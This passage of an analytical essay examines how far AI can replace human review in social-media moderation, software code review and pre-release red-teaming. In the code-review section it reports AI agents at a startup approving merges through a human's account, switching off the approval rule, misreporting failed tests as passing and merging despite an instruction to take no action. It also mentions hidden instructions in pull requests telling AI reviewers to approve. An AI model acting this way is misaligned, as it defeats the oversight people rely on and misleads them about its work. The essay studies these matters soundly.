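Meta's published precision figures give the company limited support. Precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta reported that its rate of mistakes stayed consistent in the following quarter, apart from one brief period. If models took over half of the review requests during 2025, as The Decoder reports, a general collapse in the quality of removals should have begun to show in these figures. But the figures predate the systems Meta began to deploy in 2026, leave out violations Meta missed, and cannot show whether moderation got worse for a small language group.

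Outside counts are harder to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. But such groups count the cases they hear about, and this one may have become better known. The count also doesn't separate justified takedowns from mistakes, or automated ones from human ones.

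Automated errors can also happen all at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period. Individual reviewers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to start making the same new mistake at the same time. Such an episode would barely change a quarterly average, but the affected users would all need help in the same week.

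### TikTok's cuts and its other human reviewers

TikTok has repeatedly cut its moderation staff, usually citing automation. In October 2024 it told at least 125 of its roughly 500 UK moderation and safety workers that their jobs were at risk, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). About 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators, got similar news. Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) reports that in 2025 TikTok cut 150 jobs in Germany, 300 in the Netherlands and 300 in London. The Independent's *TikTok urged to clarify how it will moderate content* reports that more than 400 London jobs were at risk and that the German cuts included the head office in Berlin.

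On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced that it wanted to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 percent of its staff there. Most were in the department responsible for moderation and safety in Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. It also planned to create 320 posts, for a net loss of about 300 (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). Another round followed within weeks (The Irish Times, *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*, 2026).

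The House of Commons science and technology committee asked TikTok what the jobs threatened by the London plan contributed, whether the company had assessed the risks to users, and whether outside contractors would take over the work. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, pointed out that TikTok had told the committee six months earlier how central the London teams were to moderation. In October 2025, TikTok told the committee that the plan was meant to make moderation faster and more effective, and that most of the people affected were not front-line moderators.

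In November TikTok wrote that the evidence pointed to an improvement "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams". It did not share that evidence or its risk assessment, so Onwurah complained that the company had "come up empty". TikTok objected that the committee's account was inaccurate, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). It cited its quarterly statistics, in which more than 99 percent of the violating content it removed came down before anyone reported it, and more than 90 percent before anyone saw it.

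TikTok's claim that most of the London jobs were not on the front line doesn't help its argument much, because a model that judges videos replaces the people who judge them. In Ireland, the threatened workers listed in a union's open letter included people who write the rules, know local languages and contexts, or specialise in dangers such as child abuse and violent extremism. These people would notice that a list of categories had become outdated or that a new coded phrase was spreading. Automating more verdicts doesn't obviously reduce a company's need for them, and may increase it.

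The reference to third parties also answers part of the committee's question about contractors, by showing that some of the work went to other people. TikTok had told UK staff by email in 2024 that it would work more closely with outside partners, and one moderator told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that roles had already moved to countries with much lower pay. Some moderators in Colombia working for the contractor Teleperformance earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in the UK. At those wages, moving a job saves 88 percent of the pay without any AI. TikTok has not told the committee how much of the London work would go to models and how much to contractors, so its job losses are poor evidence of what its models can do.

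### Why removal counts do not measure accuracy

TikTok said in 2024 that automated technology removed 80 percent of violating content. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, over 97 percent of them through automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Even if the two percentages are comparable, they measure how the company divides the work between software and human moderators. They would rise if the models improved, but also if the company dismissed its moderators and left the models unchanged.

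Such figures can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. A platform receives 1,000 violating videos in each of two periods. Between the periods, it dismisses most of its reviewers and sets its software to remove more videos.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 630 | 970 |
| Removed by people | 270 | 30 |
| Total removed | 900 | 1,000 |
| Share removed automatically | 70% | 97% |
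| Harmless videos removed | 50 | 275 |
| Violating videos left up | 150 | 275 |

The platform can truthfully say that it removes more videos than ever and that automation does 97 percent of the work. But it also removes more than five times as many harmless videos as before and misses almost twice as many violations, which readers couldn't tell from the first four rows of the table.

The proactive rate, the share of removals that a platform makes before any user reports the item, has a similar flaw. It leaves out violations that nobody finds, and it would reach 100 percent if a platform stopped acting on user reports altogether. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 89 to 95 percent in the second quarter of 2020, when the company was short of reviewers. Rosen credits better detection, which is probably most of the explanation, but acting on fewer user reports would also have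 raised the rate.

The share removed before the first view is more useful, because a violating video that nobody sees does little harm. But it also covers only the videos TikTok found. If TikTok removes 90 of 100 detected videos before anyone sees them, but fails to detect another that ten million people watch, the published figure is still 90 percent. Prevalence would capture that failure, because it counts views instead of videos.

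### Appeals, account bans and police reports

Appeals come closer to measuring errors because someone reviews the case a second time, but few people appeal. In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube reinstated 1.4 percent of the videos it had removed. This would be the true error rate only if every creator with a wrongly removed video had appealed and won. If one in four had, about 6 percent of removals would have been wrong, and if one in ten had, 14 percent. Nieman Lab (2020) cites a Financial Times report that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules, which fits the higher estimates better than 1.4 percent.

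People who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, so appealed removals include an unusually high share of errors. Applying the 50 percent success rate of appeals to all of YouTube's removals would therefore overstate the number of wrong removals, putting it at almost six million.

A reversal rate can also fall because the company reviews appeals less carefully. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook apparently processed no appeals over removals under its terrorism and organised-hate rules, so anyone counting successful appeals would have found no errors. But in the same quarter, it restored 533,000 posts without an appeal that it had removed under the terrorism rules, equal to about 6 percent of the items it acted on, and another 135,000 under the organised-hate rules. If the model that made a decision also decides the appeal, the reversal rate may fall because the model repeats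 its original mistakes.

An outside body that decides moderation disputes avoids this problem because its reviewers don't share the platform's model or budget. Its reversal rate is still weak evidence about the average decision, since it comes from disputed cases brought by a small group of determined users. The rate is better evidence about the platform's own appeals process, which isn't working if outsiders keep overturning decisions it has upheld.

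Wrongful account bans should be counted separately from wrongful post removals. Someone who loses a post can write another, but someone who loses an account may lose years of photographs, their contacts and the customers of a small business. If both count as one mistake in an average, a model that removes fewer harmless posts can look better even if it bans more innocent users. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, is for the first time examining its approach to disabling accounts, according to Meta.

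A mistaken report of child abuse wastes police time and harms anyone the police wrongly suspect. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child abuse in the last quarter of 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them, up from over 2 million in the previous quarter. Over 2 million of these were about shared images or videos of abuse, and over 660,000 were about inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult trying to arrange a meeting.

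A platform has strong reasons to report anything suspicious and almost none to avoid a useless report. If nobody at the platform reviews the material first, an investigator has to. Suppose 5 percent of the 2.6 million reports were useless and each took ten minutes to rule out. Investigators would spend over 21,000 hours a quarter on them, the full-time work of about 45 people. The greater harm would be the delay in reaching a child in danger whose case was further down the queue.

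Meta says people will continue to play a key role in critical decisions, including reports to law enforcement. This could mean that a person views each file before Meta sends it, or only that people design and supervise the system. The quarterly totals do not separate reports that a person checked from those that nobody checked, and they do not show how many were useful. A rise from 2 million to 2.6 million could reflect more abuse, better detection or more false alarms. To distinguish these, a platform could ask the police to grade a random sample of its reports and publish the results.

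### What moderators and users gain

Sparing moderators from traumatic work is a serious reason to automate. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton about a stream of pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. The Bureau's 2022 investigation of Teleperformance in Colombia found widespread occupational trauma, poor psychological support and targets that were demanding or impossible to meet.

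This harm should count against human review in the break-even calculation. In the earlier worked example, a review costs the firm 50 cents and prevents $1.20 of losses to society when 2 percent of decisions are wrong. If each review also does 20 cents of harm to the reviewer, society's break-even error rate rises from 0.83 to about 1.2 percent, and the review is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if the harm exceeds 70 cents. The harm is close to zero for an ordinary spam post but could be far above 70 cents for a video of a child being abused.

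Automation spares moderators from disturbing content only if the models review that content. Meta says it wants models to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would help. But a model that clears only easy, harmless posts increases the exposure of the moderators who remain. Suppose 5 percent of a queue is disturbing, so a moderator who reads 400 items a day sees 20 disturbing ones. If a model removes 80 percent of the queue, all of it harmless, a quarter of what remains is disturbing. Fewer moderators are then exposed, but one with the same quota sees 100 disturbing items a day, five times as many as before. Sending the work to contractors abroad doesn't reduce the exposure, and may move it to people with less support.

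Speed benefits users directly. A model can judge a video before anyone has watched it, whereas a video waiting for human review stays either visible or blocked until someone checks it. For scams and violent videos that spread within hours, a somewhat less accurate decision made immediately may prevent more harm than a better one made the next day. But a hasty decision can do more harm than a slower, more accurate one if it removes a harmless post about an election or a protest, which may no longer matter by the time an appeal restores it. A platform could use models for fast provisional decisions and have people soon check those affecting the most widely viewed posts.

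The largest gain could be in language coverage. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta says the new ones work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. If a platform has never employed reviewers for a language, the realistic alternative to a model is no review, so even a mediocre model may be an improvement. APC argues that moderation failures in the Global South have repeatedly let online abuse turn into persecution offline, so missed violations there can be exceptionally harmful.

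Models that can moderate in a language may still do it poorly, and Meta's employees say many of the failures occur outside English. Wrong removals are also harder to correct where nobody at the company speaks the language. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomes the possible benefits for neglected languages and for moderators. It asks Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders can see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* also calls on platforms to tell users whether a person or a machine removed their post, and to let them explain on appeal that the post was satire or condemned what it showed. These explanations would help reviewers correct individual errors and give the company examples of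 what its models misunderstand.

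## Code review, where human checking slows delivery

A software company has more reason to check its work carefully than a social platform, which can leave its users to suffer the effects of a wrong decision. Many bugs hurt the company itself, because its service goes down, customers complain, and engineers lose days to repairs. But checking costs the company more than the reviewers' pay, since a finished change earns nothing while it waits for review. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit programs with little supervision, have made that wait longer.

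### How a change reaches users

A developer who wants to change a program works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which asks the team to add the change to the main version. Automated tests run, and one or more colleagues read the changed lines and either approve them or ask for corrections. Once the change has the required approvals and test results, someone merges it into the main version. If it causes trouble later, the team can remove it, which is called reverting.

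Tests check the cases somebody thought of beforehand. A human reviewer can notice a missing case or see that the change solves the wrong problem, and also learns how that part of the program works.

Human review became much lighter long before AI arrived. In 1976, Fagan introduced formal inspections at IBM, with meetings, assigned roles and checklists. He reported that in some cases they found up to 80 percent of errors before testing. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), teams gave up much of this rigour from the 1990s onwards to work faster.

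### Why the queue grows

Suppose one reviewer earns $640 and can review 20 changes in an eight-hour day. Changes arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from opening a pull request to a decision is 1 ÷ (20 − a) working days, where a is the number of changes arriving per day. Suppose also that each finished change costs the company $200 per day it waits.

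| Changes per day | Average time to a decision | Reviewer's pay per change | Cost of delay per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 minutes | $64 | $20 |
| 16 | 2 hours | $40 | $50 |
| 19 | 8 hours | $34 | $200 |
| 24 | keeps growing | $32 | keeps growing |

As the reviewer gets busier, the pay per change falls while the cost of delay rises sharply. When 24 changes arrive each day, the backlog grows by four a day and reaches 80 after 20 working days.

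The delay also raises the break-even error rate. If the reviewer catches 30 percent of bugs and an escaped bug costs $10,000, review at 16 changes a day is worth its cost when more than 3 percent of changes contain a bug. At 19 changes a day, more than 7.8 percent must contain one. The company may therefore conclude that review is no longer worth its cost, even though the reviewer's catch rate and pay haven't changed.

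Hiring is the obvious answer to modest growth, since a second reviewer would cut the average time at 24 changes a day to under 40 minutes. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, had to handle much faster growth. It merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. To keep reviewing the same share of changes in the same way, it would have needed twelve times the review capacity within four months.

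The other option is to let some changes merge without human review. If half of the 24 changes skip the reviewer, the average time for the rest is one hour. The gain is smaller if the skipped changes were quick to read. A company can therefore want less human review even if it plans to keep all its reviewers.

Reviewing an agent's code can also take longer than reviewing a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code. If each review in the example took 11.8 percent longer, the average time at 16 changes a day would more than double, to about 4.2 hours. One explanation, from Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), is that a human author knows why the code looks as it does, but an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff is finished, so the reviewer has to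 reconstruct it.

Companies describe the same pattern. At Salesforce, engineers wrote code faster with AI help, but pull requests took longer to get through, and senior reviewers had to switch between several large changes a day. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that engineering directors began describing review as the new bottleneck around January 2026.

### AI reviewers and risk tiers

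The mildest response is to add an AI reviewer and keep the human one. In March 2026 Anthropic said it ran such a reviewer on nearly every pull request, and that the share receiving substantive comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. The tool did not approve changes, and approval was "still a human call" (Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). Other companies sell similar tools, and in November Anthropic launched another set of reviewing agents, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026).

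An AI reviewer does little to shorten the queue unless people spend less time reading changes themselves. Gergely has heard from many developers that colleagues now approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments, while those who still read carefully feel overloaded. These are anecdotes, but they describe how adding an AI check can make human review nominal without anyone deciding that it should be.

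Routing changes by risk is an open way to decide which ones get more human attention. Uber built a tool that estimates the risk of each change and tells developers which ones need extra care, and Cloudflare is among the companies that built their own AI reviewers. These tools direct or support human reviewers, but newer products can replace human approval. Since September 2026, GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, has let administrators count approvals from its Copilot reviewer towards the number a project requires. The feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files (GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026)). Anthropic offers a similar feature, in which a policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve (Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*).

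The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has gone further than most in automating code review. In July 2026, team member Cat Wu said that human code owners still reviewed all critical changes to the core of the product, while Claude alone reviewed many changes to its "outer layers". Reaching this point took more than six months, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). People reviewed everything at first, and the team dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching all the issues there. When a change caused an incident, the team added it to a test set that every later version of the reviewer had to pass.

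This is a reasonable way to test adequacy, because it compares people and the model on the same code and proceeds one area at a time. But a model that misses an issue in 1 percent of changes could still review 300 changes without a miss. Issues that both the model and the human reviewers overlooked also don't count as misses until they cause an incident.

In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt say the team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. By October a classifier was deciding whether each change needed zero, one or two human approvals, though some parts of the code always required a person. Changes also go through automated tests, an AI review and a separate security review, and Anthropic's own staff use them before customers do. Machine review can be repeated almost without limit.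 One pull request went through more than fifty rounds overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40 percent, the number of reverts would have risen by a fifth, though each change would have been safer by this measure. But agents make it easy to fix a bug with another change, so a team may revert less often even if its code contains as many bugs as before. Wang says the team also watches its incident rate, which would reveal the more serious bugs.

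Some developers have largely stopped reading code. Osmani describes how Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand, uses an automated gate to check the code before it merges, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Chen is the only person who needs to understand the code, and has no decade-old system to protect. Osmani doubts that the method would work for a team with many users.

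### Approving each step an agent takes

Human approval can also slow an agent down while it is still writing code. Early versions of Claude Code asked the user's permission before many steps, such as running a command. Wu recalls reading every request extremely carefully and often saying no. Anthropic has since introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether a step may go ahead. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar says it is now hard to remember ever pressing "yes".

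Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, one of which is dangerous, and a user needs ten seconds to read each request properly. Reading them all takes nearly three hours. A classifier that misses one dangerous step in five would be much better than a user who approves every request, but worse than a careful user who misses one in ten. The classifier also frees the user to let the agent do more. If the agent then takes 5,000 steps, with the same share of dangerous ones, the expected number of dangerous steps that get through is 1, compared with 0.1 when the careful user reviews 1,000 steps.

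As with other reviewers, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. The company also has to test the classifier on steps it knows are dangerous. Wu says Anthropic evaluates auto mode across its own staff and has paid several outside groups to attack it with malicious inputs, including text meant to give the agent new instructions.

### How many changes nobody reviews

The best-known figure on unreviewed AI code comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review, 22.7 percent had reviews only from AI, and 15.9 percent had visible human participation.

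It would be wrong to conclude that people wave agents' code through. Duma and colleagues also compared agents and people within the same projects, and there the difference almost vanished:

| Pull requests in the same projects | Opened by agents | Opened by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Some human participation in review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Share of human comments that instruct an AI tool | 25.9% | 1.6% |

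The high figure comes from the other projects, where, by subtraction, about 74 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only about 10 percent had human participation. Whether a pull request is reviewed therefore seems to depend far more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code. Duma and colleagues don't report how many of the unreviewed pull requests the projects merged, and their data doesn't show when a maintainer reads a change without commenting. The "human" group may also contain AI-written code. One of the heaviest users of Claude Code at the software company Honeycomb had no commits marked as AI-written, because that person had turned the marker off.

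*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) did find a large difference among outside contributors, where 82.7 percent of humans' pull requests received reviews but only 63.6 percent of agents' did. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the project's popularity. But outside contributors can't merge their own changes, so maintainers may have ignored many of the unreviewed ones, which would not harm the program.

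For private companies, the main figure comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Osmani reports its data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani thinks that nobody chose this and that reviewers couldn't keep up. Faros has a commercial interest in the figure, which is also ambiguous. It may be a count of pull requests, and if the teams' total merges grew by more than 31.3 percent, the share merged without review fell.

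### Approvals that came from an agent

A recorded human approval may not mean that a person looked at the code. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers. The team required approval from someone other than the change's author, partly to prepare for a security audit. From 3 October to the middle of the month, all 263 merges into the main version had such an approval, excluding routine bot updates. For 71 of them, or 27 percent, an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as Manji's own. Manji had made the decision in some of these cases and left it to the agent in others, but kept no record of which.

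The agents could also switch off the rule. On 29 September one ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days agents repeatedly suspended enforcement under a recorded emergency procedure. During that period a merge script logged four changes as passing their tests, although three had failed and the fourth had not yet been tested. In August, an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests.

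Delay probably made such shortcuts attractive. After the team began enforcing its rule, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours. Weekly merges nearly tripled over the same period and the team changed its tests, so the rule explains only part of the increase.

The human approvals in this case were partly automated too. One engineer let review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. That engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix an invalid figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so both changes merged without the fix.

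### Speed, bugs and incidents

In July 2026, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects as the projects moved from human review to language-model help and then to agents. Reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, tended to reach a decision faster in projects that adopted AI gradually or went quickly to agents. Review quality did not improve. The study can't show that the agents caused the faster decisions, since projects may give them the easier changes. If the finding is right, though, it is mildly encouraging for automation, because a faster review of the same quality is still a gain. Kamalı and colleagues cite a less encouraging result, that reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no additional severe ones.

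The evidence on what happens after merging is mixed. In the Faros data, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent. The 31 percent increase in unreviewed merges can't explain most of that rise unless the unreviewed changes also became more dangerous, because even if they caused every incident, incidents would have risen by only 31 percent. The average pull request was 51 percent larger, which may be part of the reason. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

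In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. According to Osmani, the AI group had about 1.7 times as many problems, and security problems were 1.5 to 2 times as common. Coding models have improved a great deal since then. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code after merging, but the changes were more often corrections.

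By contrast, the revert rate at Claude Code has been falling, and Honeycomb roughly doubled its merges on peak weekdays while keeping its systems stable. Honeycomb warns against crediting any single cause, since it reorganised and hired engineers in the same period. Both companies chose to publish their results, and companies where things went badly have less reason to. Still, these cases show that a team can merge far more code without losing control of it. None of this evidence isolates the effect of removing the human reviewer. To measure that, a company would have to randomly assign similar changes to AI review alone or to AI review plus a person.

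### The argument that human review should end

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents have made routine human inspection unnecessary. The paper draws on existing studies and presents no new data.

The first premise is that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. An agent can read the whole file, its history and the test suite, then fix a fault and rerun the tests. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from GitHub projects, the best systems went from solving under 2 percent of the problems to over 70 percent in about two years. Human reviewers also miss more than many people assume. According to a study at Microsoft, reviews rarely catch deep logic errors.

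Second, Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. A reviewer reading hundreds of plausible lines can't see the subtle errors, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Human capacity to review also stays fixed while the agents' output grows.

The third premise is that routine human review already takes more time than its benefits justify. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and often wait more than a day for useful comments on their own code. Meanwhile, as agents improve, fewer bugs remain that only a person would have caught.

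The paper concludes, more mildly than its title suggests, that an independent agent should review most changes, while people keep approving high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. People should also step in when an agent reports that it is unsure. The Claude Code team already does something close to this.

The point about capacity is hard to dispute, as the queue example shows. The evidence for the first premise is less direct, because SWE-bench gives an agent a description of the problem to fix, whereas a reviewer has to notice a problem that nobody has described. The third premise is plausible for each individual change, but the total harm could still rise. If the share of changes with a bug that only a person would catch falls from 2 to 0.5 percent while the number of changes grows twelvefold, three times as many of those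 bugs go uncaught.

### What a human reader still adds

Monperrus accepts that an agent may overlook the kinds of vulnerability that models of its family tend to write, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change merges. Some evidence suggests this would help. A developer who checked old logs found 51 occasions when a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and on 29 of them the second model found a serious bug (paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*). The developer may have used the second model mainly for risky changes, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. But the result does show that a single AI review can miss many serious bugs.

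Osmani cites a test of four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4 percent of these were flagged by only one tool. Osmani concludes that teams should run different tools together. The small overlap may also mean that the tools miss many bugs even when combined. If two independent reviewers find 50 bugs each and have only five in common, the second found a tenth of the first one's bugs. It therefore probably found about a tenth of all the bugs, which means there are around 500. Tools that specialise or raise false alarms will overlap less, so this method would overstate the number of bugs they miss. Requiring the tools to agree would discard most of their findings, but without that requirement somebody has to sort through an average of more than four per pull request.

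None of this shows that the second reviewer has to be human, since the developer used another model to catch what Claude missed. A better reason to have a person review sensitive code is that an attacker can hide instructions in a pull request telling an AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.

Another objection is that a model reviewing code rarely points out a requirement that nobody wrote down. Osmani expects this weakness to last. Monperrus replies that such questions belong in design documents, requirements and monitoring after release, and never belonged in line-by-line review. Chen's detailed plans are an example of this approach. But a plan covers only what its author foresaw, and some omissions become obvious only when somebody sees the finished change.

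Both engineers at Bashi AI said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real financial data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the code. One found a test that had passed by luck and failed in three of five further runs. An agent could have rerun that test just as easily. Part of what looks like human insight is therefore access to evidence, much of which a company can also give an agent. It is harder to give an agent a credit analyst's sense of which figures are absurd, at least until someone writes it down.

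Review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team, which the Microsoft study describes as one of its main benefits, along with easier maintenance. Monperrus says agents can explain any part of the code on demand, but admits that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That was true of most large programs before AI, but normally somebody understood each part. An agent's explanation is enough for ordinary work, but it is least reliable when the agent has misunderstood the code, which is when the team most needs an engineer who knows the code independently.

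Accountability is the objection that better models do least to answer. Osmani points out that nobody can page a model at 3 a.m. Monperrus would keep a named person accountable for regulated code and treat other automated approvals like any other quality check, for which the organisation is responsible. A company can also make authors responsible for whatever they merge, as the Claude Code team does under the rule "You land it, you own it". Clinton likewise writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers across the company own final approval, although Claude writes about 80 percent of the merged code. This can work if the owner can refuse a change and has time to understand it. An engineer who lands 40 changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 12 minutes for each, including planning.

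## Red-teaming and release review, where the failures are unknown

A code reviewer usually knows what a change is supposed to do. People who red-team a new AI model have much less to check it against, because a model that can discuss almost anything can go wrong in ways nobody has thought of. Some of their work is repeating tests for known dangers, and models can do most of that. The rest is a search for dangers nobody has described yet, which a company in a hurry can cut short without leaving a visible gap.

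### Known tests and open-ended search

A known test has a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for grading the results. To find out whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, a company can write 2,000 questions about drug interactions, run them overnight and have a second model grade the answers against a pharmacist's notes. The company can then reuse the questions to see whether the next version of the model has improved. People write the questions and check a sample of the grades, but the rest of the process needs no human review.

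Suppose the model answers all 2,000 questions well, but in long conversations it gradually encourages lonely users to stop seeing their friends. None of the questions would reveal this. Someone who chatted with the model for an evening might notice something was wrong. Once that person describes the problem, the company can write a test for it and run it on every later version, much as the Claude Code team turns incidents into test cases for its AI reviewer.

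The automated tests therefore depend on earlier searches. A company that keeps the tests but stops searching will check only for the dangers it knew about when it stopped. Its results may look better every year because each new model handles those old problems better.

### Why counting failures is not enough

A red team that reports 200 failures may have found nearly all of the model's failures or very few of them. The count depends on how long the team searched and where it looked, so a lower count for the next model can mean that the model is safer or that the team spent less time searching.

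It is more informative to know how often the same kinds of failure keep turning up. A rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of failures found

If 10 kinds of failure turned up only once among the 200, the chance that the next one reveals a new kind is about 5 percent. If 80 kinds did, the chance is about 40 percent, and the team has good reason to keep testing.

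But the estimate holds only if the team keeps searching in the same way. A team that tests only in English will eventually keep finding the same failures, and the estimate will approach zero even if the model behaves terribly in Tamil. The rule also doesn't measure severity, and the one kind of failure still missing may be the worst. Comparing two testers' findings, as code reviewers can do to estimate undiscovered bugs, has the same weakness if both testers avoid the same subjects.

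Rare failures are a separate problem, and automation helps a great deal with them. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million would occur about 100 times in 100 million real conversations, but a team that holds 10,000 test conversations has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it. An automated tester that holds a million has a 63 percent chance. At ten minutes each, a million conversations would take a person almost 90 years of full-time work. The automated tester still has to recognise the failure, which is easy for a forbidden chemical recipe and much harder for a kind of harm that nobody has defined.

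### Deadlines and OpenAI's testing time

A company can finish known tests sooner by renting more computers. Open-ended search is harder to speed up because testers base each experiment on their guess about the cause of something odd they have just noticed. It also has no natural end. If a company skips half of its standard tests, the gap shows in the report, but "no new problems found" looks the same whether the search lasted four days or four months.

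A simple model shows which failures a short search misses. If a team has the same chance of finding a given failure on each day of searching, its chances depend on the average time that failure takes to find:

| Average time needed to find the failure | Chance of finding it in 5 days | Chance of finding it in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10 days | 39% | almost 100% |
| 60 days | 8% | 95% |
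| 600 days | 0.8% | 26% |

The shorter search still finds the obvious problems, so it can produce a respectable list of failures, but it misses most of those that take patience to find. Ten times as many testers would raise the 8 percent to 57 percent if they never duplicated one another's work, which is unlikely.

OpenAI appears to have made a cut of about this size. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had reduced safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week, whereas OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model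 safety testing* (2025) adds that testers also had fewer resources. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Within days it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles severe risks from its models. When a reporter later asked about the cut, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework.

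OpenAI said when it announced the framework that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs evaluations that can keep up. It had built a growing set of automated evaluations and would continue to have experts do "deep dives". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, describes the automated evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

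This is a sensible arrangement for small updates. If millions of people have used a model for a year, a slightly improved version does not need another six months of testing. Elapsed time is also a crude measure of testing, since fifty testers can put in as many hours in four days as ten can in twenty. But running known tests more efficiently doesn't address the complaint about the search for unknown failures. To judge whether OpenAI had cut that search, an outsider would need to know how many hours experts spent on it for each release, and how much each new model differed from the last.

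The framework already includes part of the critics' point, because it treats the result of any one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is unable to, because someone with more time or a better method may find a way to get the model to do it.

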